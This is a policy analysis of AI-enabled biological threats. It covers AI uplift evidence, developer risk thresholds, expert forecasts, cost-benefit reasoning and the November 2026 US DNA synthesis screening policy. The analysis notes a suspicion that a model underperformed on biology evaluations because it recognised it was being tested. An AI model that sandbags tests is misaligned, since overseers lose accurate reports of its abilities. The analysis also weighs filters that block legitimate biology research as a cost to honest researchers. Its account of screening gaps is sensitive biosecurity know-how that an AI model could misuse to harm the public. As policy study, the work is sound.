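# Comparing government options against AI-enabled biological threats: cost, speed and political risk

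## The threat, the four options and the three criteria

An AI-enabled biological threat is the deliberate or reckless release of a harmful biological agent, such as a virus, bacterium or toxin, that artificial intelligence made easier to plan, design or produce. Governments can monitor for warning signs at low cost, work with the companies that build AI systems, pay for expensive laboratory tests, or inform the public. These options differ in cost, in how soon they work and in political risk. How much each one reduces the danger is harder to estimate because such releases are rare.

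### How AI could help an attacker

The most familiar systems are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, summarise research and suggest why an experiment failed. Researchers measure that last skill with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory troubleshooting. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, reports that the best model in the original study scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities. Scores have risen since. SecureBio, an independent group that tests AI models for biological risk, puts OpenAI's newest flagship at about 61% in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). That figure comes from a version with some safeguards switched off and excludes questions the model refused, so it reflects the model's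 knowledge rather than what an ordinary user can get from it.

A biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, that produces biological designs rather than conversation. Scientists have used two such models, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues note that this is still far from a weapon, because writing a genome, building a viable organism and building one that harms people are distinct achievements, and no published study has taken a novel human pathogen from AI design to laboratory proof. But these tools are harder to control than chatbots. A chatbot can refuse a request, while a DNA model cannot assess what its user intends. Many are also free to download. One survey cited in the review counted 1,107 tools in 76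 countries, and of those it examined closely and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. Developers cannot recall a model once they have released it this way.

Agents are language models connected to software, databases or laboratory equipment so that they can carry out a series of steps instead of only describing them. In three experiments covered by the same review, instructions written by an OpenAI model correctly directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, an October 2026 article in Homeland Security Newswire, says there is no public evidence that an agent has started a weapons project on its own, bought materials for one or released a pathogen. It warns that agents might remove some of the difficulty from a project that a person has started.

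Uplift is the usual term for how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they already have. It depends greatly on who is using the AI. According to Chan and colleagues, lone actors gain information but still lack skill and equipment, whereas an organised group can pool skills and put the same information to practical use. States gain least in relative terms, since they start from a high base. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that experts at a Washington roundtable in June 2025 drew a similar distinction. They said that chatbots may increase the number of people able to attempt something dangerous, and that design tools may increase what the most capable can do.

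### What developers and outside testers report

OpenAI and Anthropic each set thresholds for biological risk, and both say their newest models have passed a lower threshold but not a higher one.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" cannot be released until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards during development. GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, both meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). OpenAI does not claim that either has reached Critical in biology, but a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, says the company is "beginning to prepare" for that. A High label does not prove that a model is dangerous,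 since *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety document for an earlier product, shows that the company applied the label as a precaution when it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help novices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, defines the CB-1 threshold as the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the CB-2 threshold as the ability to replace experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and it came to the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Its November model, Mythos 5.2, has not crossed CB-2 either.

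The evidence for that last judgment is more mixed than the label suggests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which participants tackled research scenarios with the model's help. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as mistaking a minor variation on existing work for a new idea. The blogger agrees with the decision but fairly complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it. A government should take that complaint seriously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its changes, so the company that sells the model also sets the threshold and can change it.

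Outside testers broadly support "not yet". SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra had improved on some biology tests and slipped on others, with no distinct step change. OpenAI also asked two leading pandemic scientists to test whether a version without safeguards could produce new threat ideas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into anything creative or novel. However, a third tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and thezvi suspects that the model did worse elsewhere because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem with its own newest models. Their outputs more often mention a suspected test, which the company says makes behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug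 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). If recognising a test does distort the results, they are more likely to understate a model's ability than to overstate it.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that AI changes the threat much, because they think knowledge was never the main obstacle. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, a newsletter essay from early 2024, argues that producing a biological weapon takes specialised equipment, practical know-how and repeated experiments, and that anyone who has all of these probably does not need a chatbot. It therefore recommends controlling the physical supply chain, including synthesis machines, DNA orders and remotely operated laboratories, and leaving software unregulated because it spreads too easily for any government to contain.

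CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that even non-experts can already cause biological harm without AI, and that an AI-generated design is harmless until someone makes it. This suggests that AI adds less to the threat than headlines imply. Governments still have reason to be concerned, because the danger existed before chatbots and general safeguards were already worth having.

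Early experiments found little or no benefit from AI. In OpenAI's test of 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain over internet access alone. The research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a chatbot. A 2025 trial also found that AI did not significantly improve novices' completion of hands-on laboratory tasks. But a 2026 study of computer-based biology tasks found novices with AI 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Chan and colleagues, who review all four studies, conclude that AI helps mainly with digital work and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier.

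The sceptics' claim that a chatbot could add little to what the internet already offers looks weak now that models outscore virologists on troubleshooting questions. Their claim about equipment and bench work has held up much better, though automation is gradually weakening it.

Intent is the least understood barrier. Few groups have ever wanted to kill at random on a large scale. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times report from September 2026, cites one that did, Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. That attack was chemical, but people who work on biological risk cite it because AI might lower the barriers for a similar group. Also in September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons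 development. It blocked them, and *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary (Gounder, 2026), notes that no law required it to. That these users were scientists fits the view that AI is most useful to people who already have some skill. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists have reached no consensus on the size of the risk.

### Four things a government can do

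An attack has planning stages and physical stages. In a separate report on the pathways to biological harm, CSET treats each stage as a point where policy can intervene. The four options act at different points along that path.

Low-cost monitoring means watching points that materials or samples already pass through. The clearest example is synthesis screening, in which suppliers of synthetic DNA or RNA check each order and the customer before shipping. The United States introduced new rules on such orders in November 2026. Biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise", according to a Science headline in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Low-cost monitoring also includes biosurveillance, the routine collection and analysis of samples or health data to notice outbreaks early, though some biosurveillance programmes have been expensive.

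Industry collaboration means government and AI companies share money, staff, models or test results. The United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant both to speed up medical research with AI and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

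Costly testing programmes aim to measure the danger directly. The main example is the wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work, some with AI and some without, as the novices did in 2025. Written tests are much faster, but they cannot show whether a person could do the work. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. Wet-lab trials come closer to showing practical ability, but nobody can test a person actually building a bioweapon, as Steph Guerra of RAND says in the Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Researchers have to use harmless substitutes instead.

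Public awareness covers warnings, preparedness advice and campaigns that ask people to act. In 1976 the United States government urged the whole population to get vaccinated against a swine flu epidemic that did not occur, and officials have disagreed since then about what to learn from it.

### Cost, implementation time, political risk and the risk removed

The first criterion is cost, and a single total leaves out most of it, including who pays and whether they pay once or every year. Taxpayers and companies both fund the British lab, for example. We also need to count burdens that never appear in a budget. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's general-release model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Organisations that want the full version must apply for it. This safeguard takes up honest researchers' time and gives them worse answers,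 but it would appear free in a comparison that counted only public spending.

Implementation time runs from a government's decision to the day the measure works in practice, not just to its announcement. A screening rule works once suppliers are checking orders, and a campaign works once people have followed its advice. Delay matters because AI develops quickly. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 seven weeks later, on 9 November. Testing already lags behind new models. A participant at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022.

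Political risk is the chance that a measure is blocked or reversed, or that its sponsors lose public support because of it. This can happen before adoption, when companies object or a legislature refuses to fund the measure, or years later, after a false alarm or a scandal. Relman fears the second kind, and warned that "one screw-up" would destroy the public's remaining trust in science.

These three criteria describe the burden of a measure and say nothing about its benefit. A government that used them alone would always pick the cheapest, quickest and least controversial option, which is often to do nothing. So any comparison needs a fourth quantity, the risk removed. It starts from expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. If *p* is the yearly probability of an attack and *H* the harm, and a measure changes them to *p′* and *H′*, then

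risk removed per year = (*p* × *H*) − (*p′* × *H′*).

Screening orders lowers *p*. Early detection mostly lowers *H*, by catching an outbreak while it is small.

In an invented example, the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and the harm is £500 billion. The expected loss is then £500 million a year, and a measure that stops a tenth of attacks reduces it by £50 million. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the same measure reduces the expected loss by only £5 million. At £20 million a year, the measure would be worth its cost in the first case but not in the second.

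How much risk a safeguard removes also depends on what other safeguards are in place. Suppose two safeguards each stop half of all attempts. If they fail independently, a quarter of attempts get past both, so the second removes only a quarter of the original risk. If the same trick defeats both, the second removes no risk. Defence in depth, which means placing several safeguards in series so that no single failure decides the outcome, therefore works best when the safeguards differ in kind. Testing reduces risk only indirectly, when its results lead someone to make a better decision. Economists call this benefit the value of information.

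### Why a rare, severe threat is hard to budget for

A finance ministry can judge most public spending by its results, for example by comparing road crashes from one year to the next after a safety scheme begins. This is much harder for rare attacks. If an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, there is about a 97% chance that thirty years will pass without one. A programme that halves the yearly risk raises that chance to 98.5%. Thirty years without an attack is therefore almost no evidence of whether the programme worked, and most of the existing record predates the AI systems in question.

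A biodefence programme's mistakes are visible even though its successes are not. BioWatch, the American programme that samples city air for biological agents, lost trust because of false positives, many of which came from naturally occurring microbes. Measures that also help against ordinary disease are easier to defend in a budget round because they produce visible benefits even in years without an attack. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable called such capacity "no-regret".

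On the invented numbers above, scrapping the £20 million programme saves £600 million over thirty years, and one attack costs more than 800 times that. This comparison alone doesn't show that the programme is worth keeping, because it leaves out how much of the risk the money removes. The same argument would justify almost any programme, including a useless one. Ministers also have a political incentive to scrap the programme, since a minister who does so has a 97% chance of seeing thirty years without an attack, whether or not the cut was wise.

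## How likely an attack is and how much safeguards would help: the 2025 expert forecasts

A government needs an estimate of the yearly chance of an attack to judge whether such a cut is wise, but there have been too few attacks to calculate one from past cases. The usual substitute is to ask experts or people with a good record of predicting other things. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the largest exercise of this kind on AI and biological weapons. It published the results in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025). LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots.

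### What the forecasters predicted

The panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. According to TIME, the institute questioned them between December 2024 and February 2025. It asked them to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

The forecasts don't quite match the threat a government wants to budget for. They leave out attacks that kill fewer people, and they include laboratory accidents, at least under the definition of "human-caused" that the institute gave in a later survey.

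The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The institute then described thirteen abilities AI might gain and asked for a new estimate for each. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the written test of laboratory troubleshooting. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

The median risk forecast is higher for a world in which AI has done well on a written test than for one in which half of non-experts can make a live virus, even though the second sounds more dangerous. The gap is small enough to be noise in a panel of 46, but it is a reason not to read much into the second digit of any of these figures.

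The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to assume that AI had already enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus. The panel then considered two safeguards, described in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. First, AI companies would keep their most capable models proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and protect them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering questions it should refuse. Second, the major economies would legally require synthesis screening. With both safeguards in place, the panel's median forecast in the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%.

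The 0.4% forecast assumes both measures are in place, so it gives little guidance to a government that can secure only one. The government also cannot attribute half of the fall to each measure, because their effects may overlap. The requirement to keep models proprietary can apply only to models that developers have not yet released.

In the influenza scenario, safeguards lower the forecast risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a fall of 0.85 percentage points. TIME's article and the study's abstract both give the 0.4% alongside the 1.5% and omit the 1.25%, which wrongly suggests a fall of 1.1 points.

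### Whether AI has met the conditions

AI met the test condition almost immediately. By April 2025, SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists on the test. Most of the panel had not expected this until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

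The influenza condition looked far from met in mid-2025. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in which AI made no significant difference to novices' laboratory work. Of the novices with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone.

A second survey casts doubt on whether the risk today is 1.5%, even though AI has passed the test. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the institute's survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the Active Site trial. Active Site had first approached the institute in August 2025, months after o3 passed the test. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

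Differences between the two panels may explain part of the gap, and some of the second group may not have known about the test result. A forecast of how likely one event is if another happens can also reflect what else the second event implies. Someone who learns in January 2025 that AI will soon match top virologists also learns that AI is improving faster than expected, and may raise the forecast for that reason too. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% therefore does not measure how much danger the test result adds by itself.

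When the respondents learned how little AI had helped the novices, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. They also gave forecasts for two possible results of a later trial. The median was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half succeeded, which is almost the same as the first panel's answer for the influenza scenario.

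A government would therefore do better to start from 0.2% or 0.3%, and to treat figures above 1% as estimates of the risk if AI starts giving novices a lot of practical help.

### What a programme must achieve to pay for itself

Even a rough forecast lets a government work backwards from the cost of a programme. Let *C* be its yearly cost, *D* the deaths that an epidemic would cause and *V* the value placed on preventing one death. The programme breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of an epidemic by

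*C* ÷ (*D* × *V*).

If each death is valued at $10 million, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people does $1 trillion of harm. A programme that costs $100 million a year would therefore break even if it cut the annual probability of such an epidemic by 0.01 percentage points, or one epidemic every 10,000 years. The safeguards in the forecasting study would cut it by 0.85 percentage points, 85 times the break-even amount. That would avert at least 850 expected deaths a year, worth $8.5 billion.

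The result depends heavily on the assumed size of the risk and on which countries' deaths are counted. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and the United Kingdom about 0.8%. If an epidemic killed people everywhere in proportion to population, 100,000 deaths would include about 4,000 Americans and 800 Britons.

| Case | Forecast fall in yearly risk (points) | Expected deaths averted a year | Value a year | Cut that justifies $100 million a year (points) |
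|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths count | 0.85 | 850 | $8.5 billion | 0.01 |
| All deaths count, risk ten times smaller | 0.085 | 85 | $850 million | 0.01 |
| Only American deaths count | 0.85 | 34 | $340 million | 0.25 |
| Only British deaths count | 0.85 | about 7 | $68 million | 1.25 |
| Only American deaths count, risk ten times smaller | 0.085 | about 3 | $34 million | 0.25 |

If the risk is ten times smaller, the programme needs the same absolute cut, but that cut is much harder to achieve because it is a larger share of the risk. The programme must remove less than 1% of the risk in the first row, where AI has raised it to 1.25%, and 8% in the second.

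Counting only national deaths makes a bigger difference. A British programme would then have to eliminate the entire 1.25% risk to break even, and the safeguards in the study would be worth $68 million a year to Britain, too little to justify spending $100 million. The same safeguards are worth billions to the world. Because the protection crosses borders, each country has a reason to wait for another to pay, a problem governments can avoid by sharing the cost.

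These calculations understate the benefit of safeguards by using the smallest epidemic that counts and ignoring economic damage. They also assume that AI has already raised the risk, which makes the benefit look larger. If the risk is 0.3% and all deaths are counted, a $100 million programme must remove one-thirtieth of the risk to justify its cost. Some of that risk comes from laboratory accidents, which AI safeguards would not prevent.

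### How far the forecasters disagree

Individual forecasts varied widely around the median. In the second survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times higher. On the assumptions above, removing the whole risk would be worth $50 million a year if the risk were 0.005%, so a $100 million programme would lose money even if it worked perfectly. If the risk were 1%, removing it would be worth $10 billion a year. The range narrowed after the forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, though this may be partly because they copied one another.

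The 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately gave a median risk of 0.18%, which fell to 0.10% after they saw the results. Their accuracy is some reason to prefer the lower figures, but people who are good at predicting a laboratory trial may not be good at predicting terrorism.

Knowledge of viruses did not help much in forecasting the trial either. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to succeed without AI and 40% with it, while the median superforecaster expected 8% and 16%. In interviews for *Virologist Opinions*, virologists had doubted that general AI models could help novices write detailed experimental plans. The survey partly fits that view, because the virologists expected a smaller proportional gain from AI than the superforecasters did, though a slightly larger one in percentage points. Their larger mistake was to overestimate how often novices would succeed,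 with or without AI.

The first survey's panel expected AI to take longer to pass the written test than it did, and the second survey's panel overestimated how much AI would help with laboratory work. These errors are in opposite directions, so it is hard to say whether the risk estimate should be corrected up or down.

The forecasts are also hard to compare because their questions are worded differently. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a survey in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to prevent it. That is about 3% a year, ten times the institute's median. But those researchers were judging weapons of every kind, and their definition of catastrophe included $100 billion of damage, which is equivalent to only 10,000 deaths if each death is valued at $10 million.

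Splitting a forecast into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI does this for attacks by individuals and groups of up to five people. He estimates:

- how many people have a relevant level of education;
- what share of them could make a virus;
- what share the authorities would catch or stop;
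- what share would try in a given year;
- how often an attempt would start an epidemic;
- how many people the epidemic would kill.

He then supposes that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. The number of people able to do it rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

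The weakest step in Righetti's estimate is the share of science graduates who would try, which he puts at about 3 in 100 million a year and doubles in the AI scenario. Laboratory trials can improve the estimate of how many people could make a virus, but not of how many want to. His 90% range for the yearly risk in the AI scenario is 0.15% to 13%.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasters usually improve by comparing their predictions with what happened. They can hardly do that here, because a year without such an epidemic is almost as likely if the annual risk is 1.5% as if it is 0.3%.

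In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) contrast biological attacks with cybercrime, where analysts can correct a bad estimate against records of breaches and losses. They find no equivalent records for biological attacks. There have been effectively no sophisticated modern attacks, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the death toll is hypothetical. They conclude that the evidence cannot yet support a numerical safety threshold for biology and decline to propose one.

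Risk models can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, Walsh (2024) took the accuracy scores from OpenAI's early test of GPT-4 and treated them as the chances of success at five successive steps. He multiplied them and assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. This gave 500 expected deaths with the internet alone and 1,700 with the chatbot. The scores with the chatbot were only slightly higher, and the difference was not statistically significant, but multiplying all five more than tripled the estimated risk. Walsh presented the exercise as purely theoretical.

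Secrecy makes forecasts even harder to check. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers of an earlier forecasting tournament with 169 participants did not ask for written reasons on catastrophic pathogens, because the discussion itself might have spread dangerous ideas. This was a sensible precaution, but it left governments with no arguments to examine behind the forecasts.

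### Why the worst epidemics dominate the sum

The calculations so far count exactly 100,000 deaths for every epidemic. Some would kill far more people, and these can account for most of the expected loss.

Suppose the 0.3% is right and each tenfold rise in deaths makes an epidemic ten times less likely. The yearly chance of at least a million deaths is then 0.03%, the chance of at least ten million is 0.003%, and so on up to the world's whole population. Expected deaths are then about 3,700 a year, compared with 300 if every epidemic killed 100,000. More than 60% of the 3,700 come from the one epidemic in a hundred that kills over ten million people.

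If each tenfold rise in deaths instead makes an epidemic a hundred times less likely, the total falls to about 600. The panel estimated only the chance of passing 100,000 deaths, so its answers fit both assumptions equally well. A government's estimate of the benefit could therefore differ sixfold depending on which assumption it chose.

The same is true of Righetti's figures. His central estimate for the AI scenario is 14,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. If that uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of high values, the average is close to 60,000, and a government that budgets on the central estimate leaves out most of the expected harm.

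The economist Martin Weitzman made the general argument in a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change. He reasoned that because we have seen few extreme events, we have to guess how widely outcomes vary as well as what the average is. That uncertainty about the spread gives the distribution a "fat tail", meaning extreme outcomes are more probable than a bell curve would suggest. He also made the standard assumption that losses hurt more the poorer people become. As outcomes approach total ruin, the harm can then grow faster than the probability shrinks, so that the expected loss has no limit unless the analyst imposes one, and the answer depends largely on where that limit is.

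William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this happens only if the tail is fat enough and people place a practically unlimited value on avoiding ruin. An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the sum stays finite unless we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent. But Weitzman is still right that a single cost-benefit figure deserves little confidence when the tail matters most and the evidence about it is thinnest.

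### Precaution and its costs

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein examined whether a government facing such uncertain probabilities should guard against the worst case instead of calculating risks. He rejected the strong form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might cause serious harm. Both regulation and inaction can cause serious harm, so applying the principle consistently would forbid everything.

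Sunstein defended a narrower rule, under which a government may choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad if the worst outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can assign meaningful probabilities to them. He added that the government must still consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates.

Whether this rule applies to AI-enabled biological threats depends on how informative the forecasts are. Respectable estimates differ 200-fold, so the forecasts do not settle the probability. But they are better than complete ignorance, since three-quarters of the second panel put the risk at 1% a year or less. A government therefore has more reason to test its plans against a range of probabilities than to ignore probability altogether.

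The main objection to precaution is that it also gives up real benefits. Walsh says that risk managers should weigh any added danger against the technology's benefits, which are just as hard to measure. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this for research as a whole, comparing the benefits of science with forecasts of biological catastrophe. A natural pandemic is also among the worst cases, and an AI filter that blocks legitimate biology questions might delay a vaccine, so guarding against an attack could make a natural catastrophe more likely.

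Worst-case reasoning can also justify almost any expense. If each death is valued at $10 million, the loss of all eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, and lowering the yearly chance of that by one in a billion would be worth $80 million. No one could prove or disprove that a programme had achieved such a small reduction, so its supporters could defend the budget forever. The same calculation could justify programmes against asteroids, nuclear war or any other disaster. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not judge each one separately. Preventing one uses resources that the others need, so it may be right not to prevent some of them, even if each programme would pass a cost-benefit test by itself.

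The break-even calculation offers some protection against this if a government uses it to test a programme rather than advertise one. With all deaths counted, a $100 million programme has to remove about one-thirtieth of a 0.3% risk, or one-twentieth of a 0.2% risk, to break even. People can debate a claim of that size using evidence, such as how many suppliers screen their orders or how often a model's safeguards fail. No such evidence exists for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone, so a finance ministry has good reason to refuse a programme that breaks even only by assuming one.

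## Checking orders for synthetic DNA: the United States policy of November 2026

Synthesis screening is one programme whose reach a government can measure. It applies when a design is turned into physical material, which laboratories have usually bought from specialist companies.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. The policy applies to DNA and RNA, the two nucleic acids, and makes screening a condition of federal research money.

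### How a supplier screens an order

The customer sends the supplier a sequence, a string of letters that stand for nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Software compares the string with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that the aim of this screening is to stop dangerous material from being shipped without scrutiny, not to review every biology experiment.

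A match does not show that the customer means harm, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need sequences from dangerous pathogens. The supplier therefore has to find out who is ordering and why. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) describes two rounds of checks. When a customer opens an account, the supplier checks the name against watchlists and confirms the employer, the email address and the purpose of the research. If the software later flags an order, staff search for publications, patents and institutional records that would explain it. They may also ask the customer for proof of a grant or a safety approval.

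An employee then decides whether to ship the order, refuse it or ask for more information. If doubts remain, the supplier reports the order to the authorities. NSTM-6 adds a second line of reporting, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a November 2026 analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats. The screener, the organisation that runs the sequence check, must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Suppliers must keep their records for at least eight years, so investigators could trace a purchase long after the sale.

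### From voluntary guidance to a funding condition

Screening began as a private initiative. After scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, private groups looked for ways to prevent misuse (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). By the middle of that decade they had written screening software that suppliers could choose to use. In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order properly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists this among the episodes that showed how easily existing safeguards could fail. Also in 2006, a federal advisory board recommended that the government focus on the point of ordering synthetic DNA.

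Four years later, the Department of Health and Human Services published its first guidance, the *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). It was voluntary, and a draft had drawn just 22 public responses. The department's broader 2023 guidance was also voluntary.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led to the first screening rule tied to federal funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the rule, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, on 29 April 2024. Under it, researchers with federal funding could buy only from suppliers that said they screened orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the planned timetable. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would check sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. From 13 October 2026, they would check sequences as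 short as 50 nucleotides and look for harmful functions as well as listed organisms.

President Trump withdrew Biden's order in January 2025, which left it unclear how much of the framework still applied. On 5 May he signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but the office took 15 months longer. In the meantime, accounts of its status conflicted. ChinaTalk wrote in September 2026 that the administration had "nixed" the framework, yet on 2 October Ram (2026) warned suppliers in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the framework's stricter stage would begin on the 13th and that the promised guidance had not appeared. NSTM-6 replaced the framework on 5 November, 23 days after the stricter stage was due to begin.

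The new policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and reaches full force in October 2027. Although the measure is cheap, its implementation time is about 29 months, counted from Executive Order 14292. Officials took 18 of those months to produce the policy, which leaves 11 for suppliers, universities and regulators to put it into practice.

### What NSTM-6 requires

Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified companies ("Adherent Suppliers"). These companies must send every order of 50 nucleotides or more to an approved screener, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records.

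The biggest change from 2024 is that suppliers can no longer just vouch for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the screening standards and check whether screeners meet them. It will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and run mock attacks to test whether screeners and suppliers catch them. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, the health department will publish the list of certified suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture.

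NSTM-6 also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. The 2024 framework applied to the sale of these machines. The new policy also requires the machines to block any job that an approved screener has not authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. These rules apply to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but does not oblige them to. This gap worries Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, one of several biosecurity experts cited in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Science's reporting.

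Penalties fall mainly on buyers. A researcher who breaches the policy can lose federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The government can also use the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding it, because the policy links compliance to federal payments. One researcher's breach can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchasing centrally instead of trusting each laboratory to follow the rules.

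### Buyers and suppliers outside the policy

NSTM-6 does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Executive Order 14292 had aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25% of US human pathogen research. NSTM-6 only encourages such screening, and NTI notes that it includes no plan for achieving it and no means of enforcing it.

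That 25% is a share of research, so it does not mean that the policy stops three-quarters of attacks. An attacker who wants to avoid a check has a reason to look for a seller that does not make one. Most of the protection against such a person has to come from the policy's side effects on suppliers. A company that needs certification to sell to universities may find it simplest to screen all its customers. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that this will happen, but nothing requires it, and a company with only private customers has little reason to screen them.

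The same incentive could influence suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and argue that foreign suppliers would accept American rules to keep access to that market. They suggest that regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. But their argument concerns rules for the whole American market. Pharmaceutical companies are among the main buyers, and many of their orders involve no federal grant, so NSTM-6 must directly cover less of the market.

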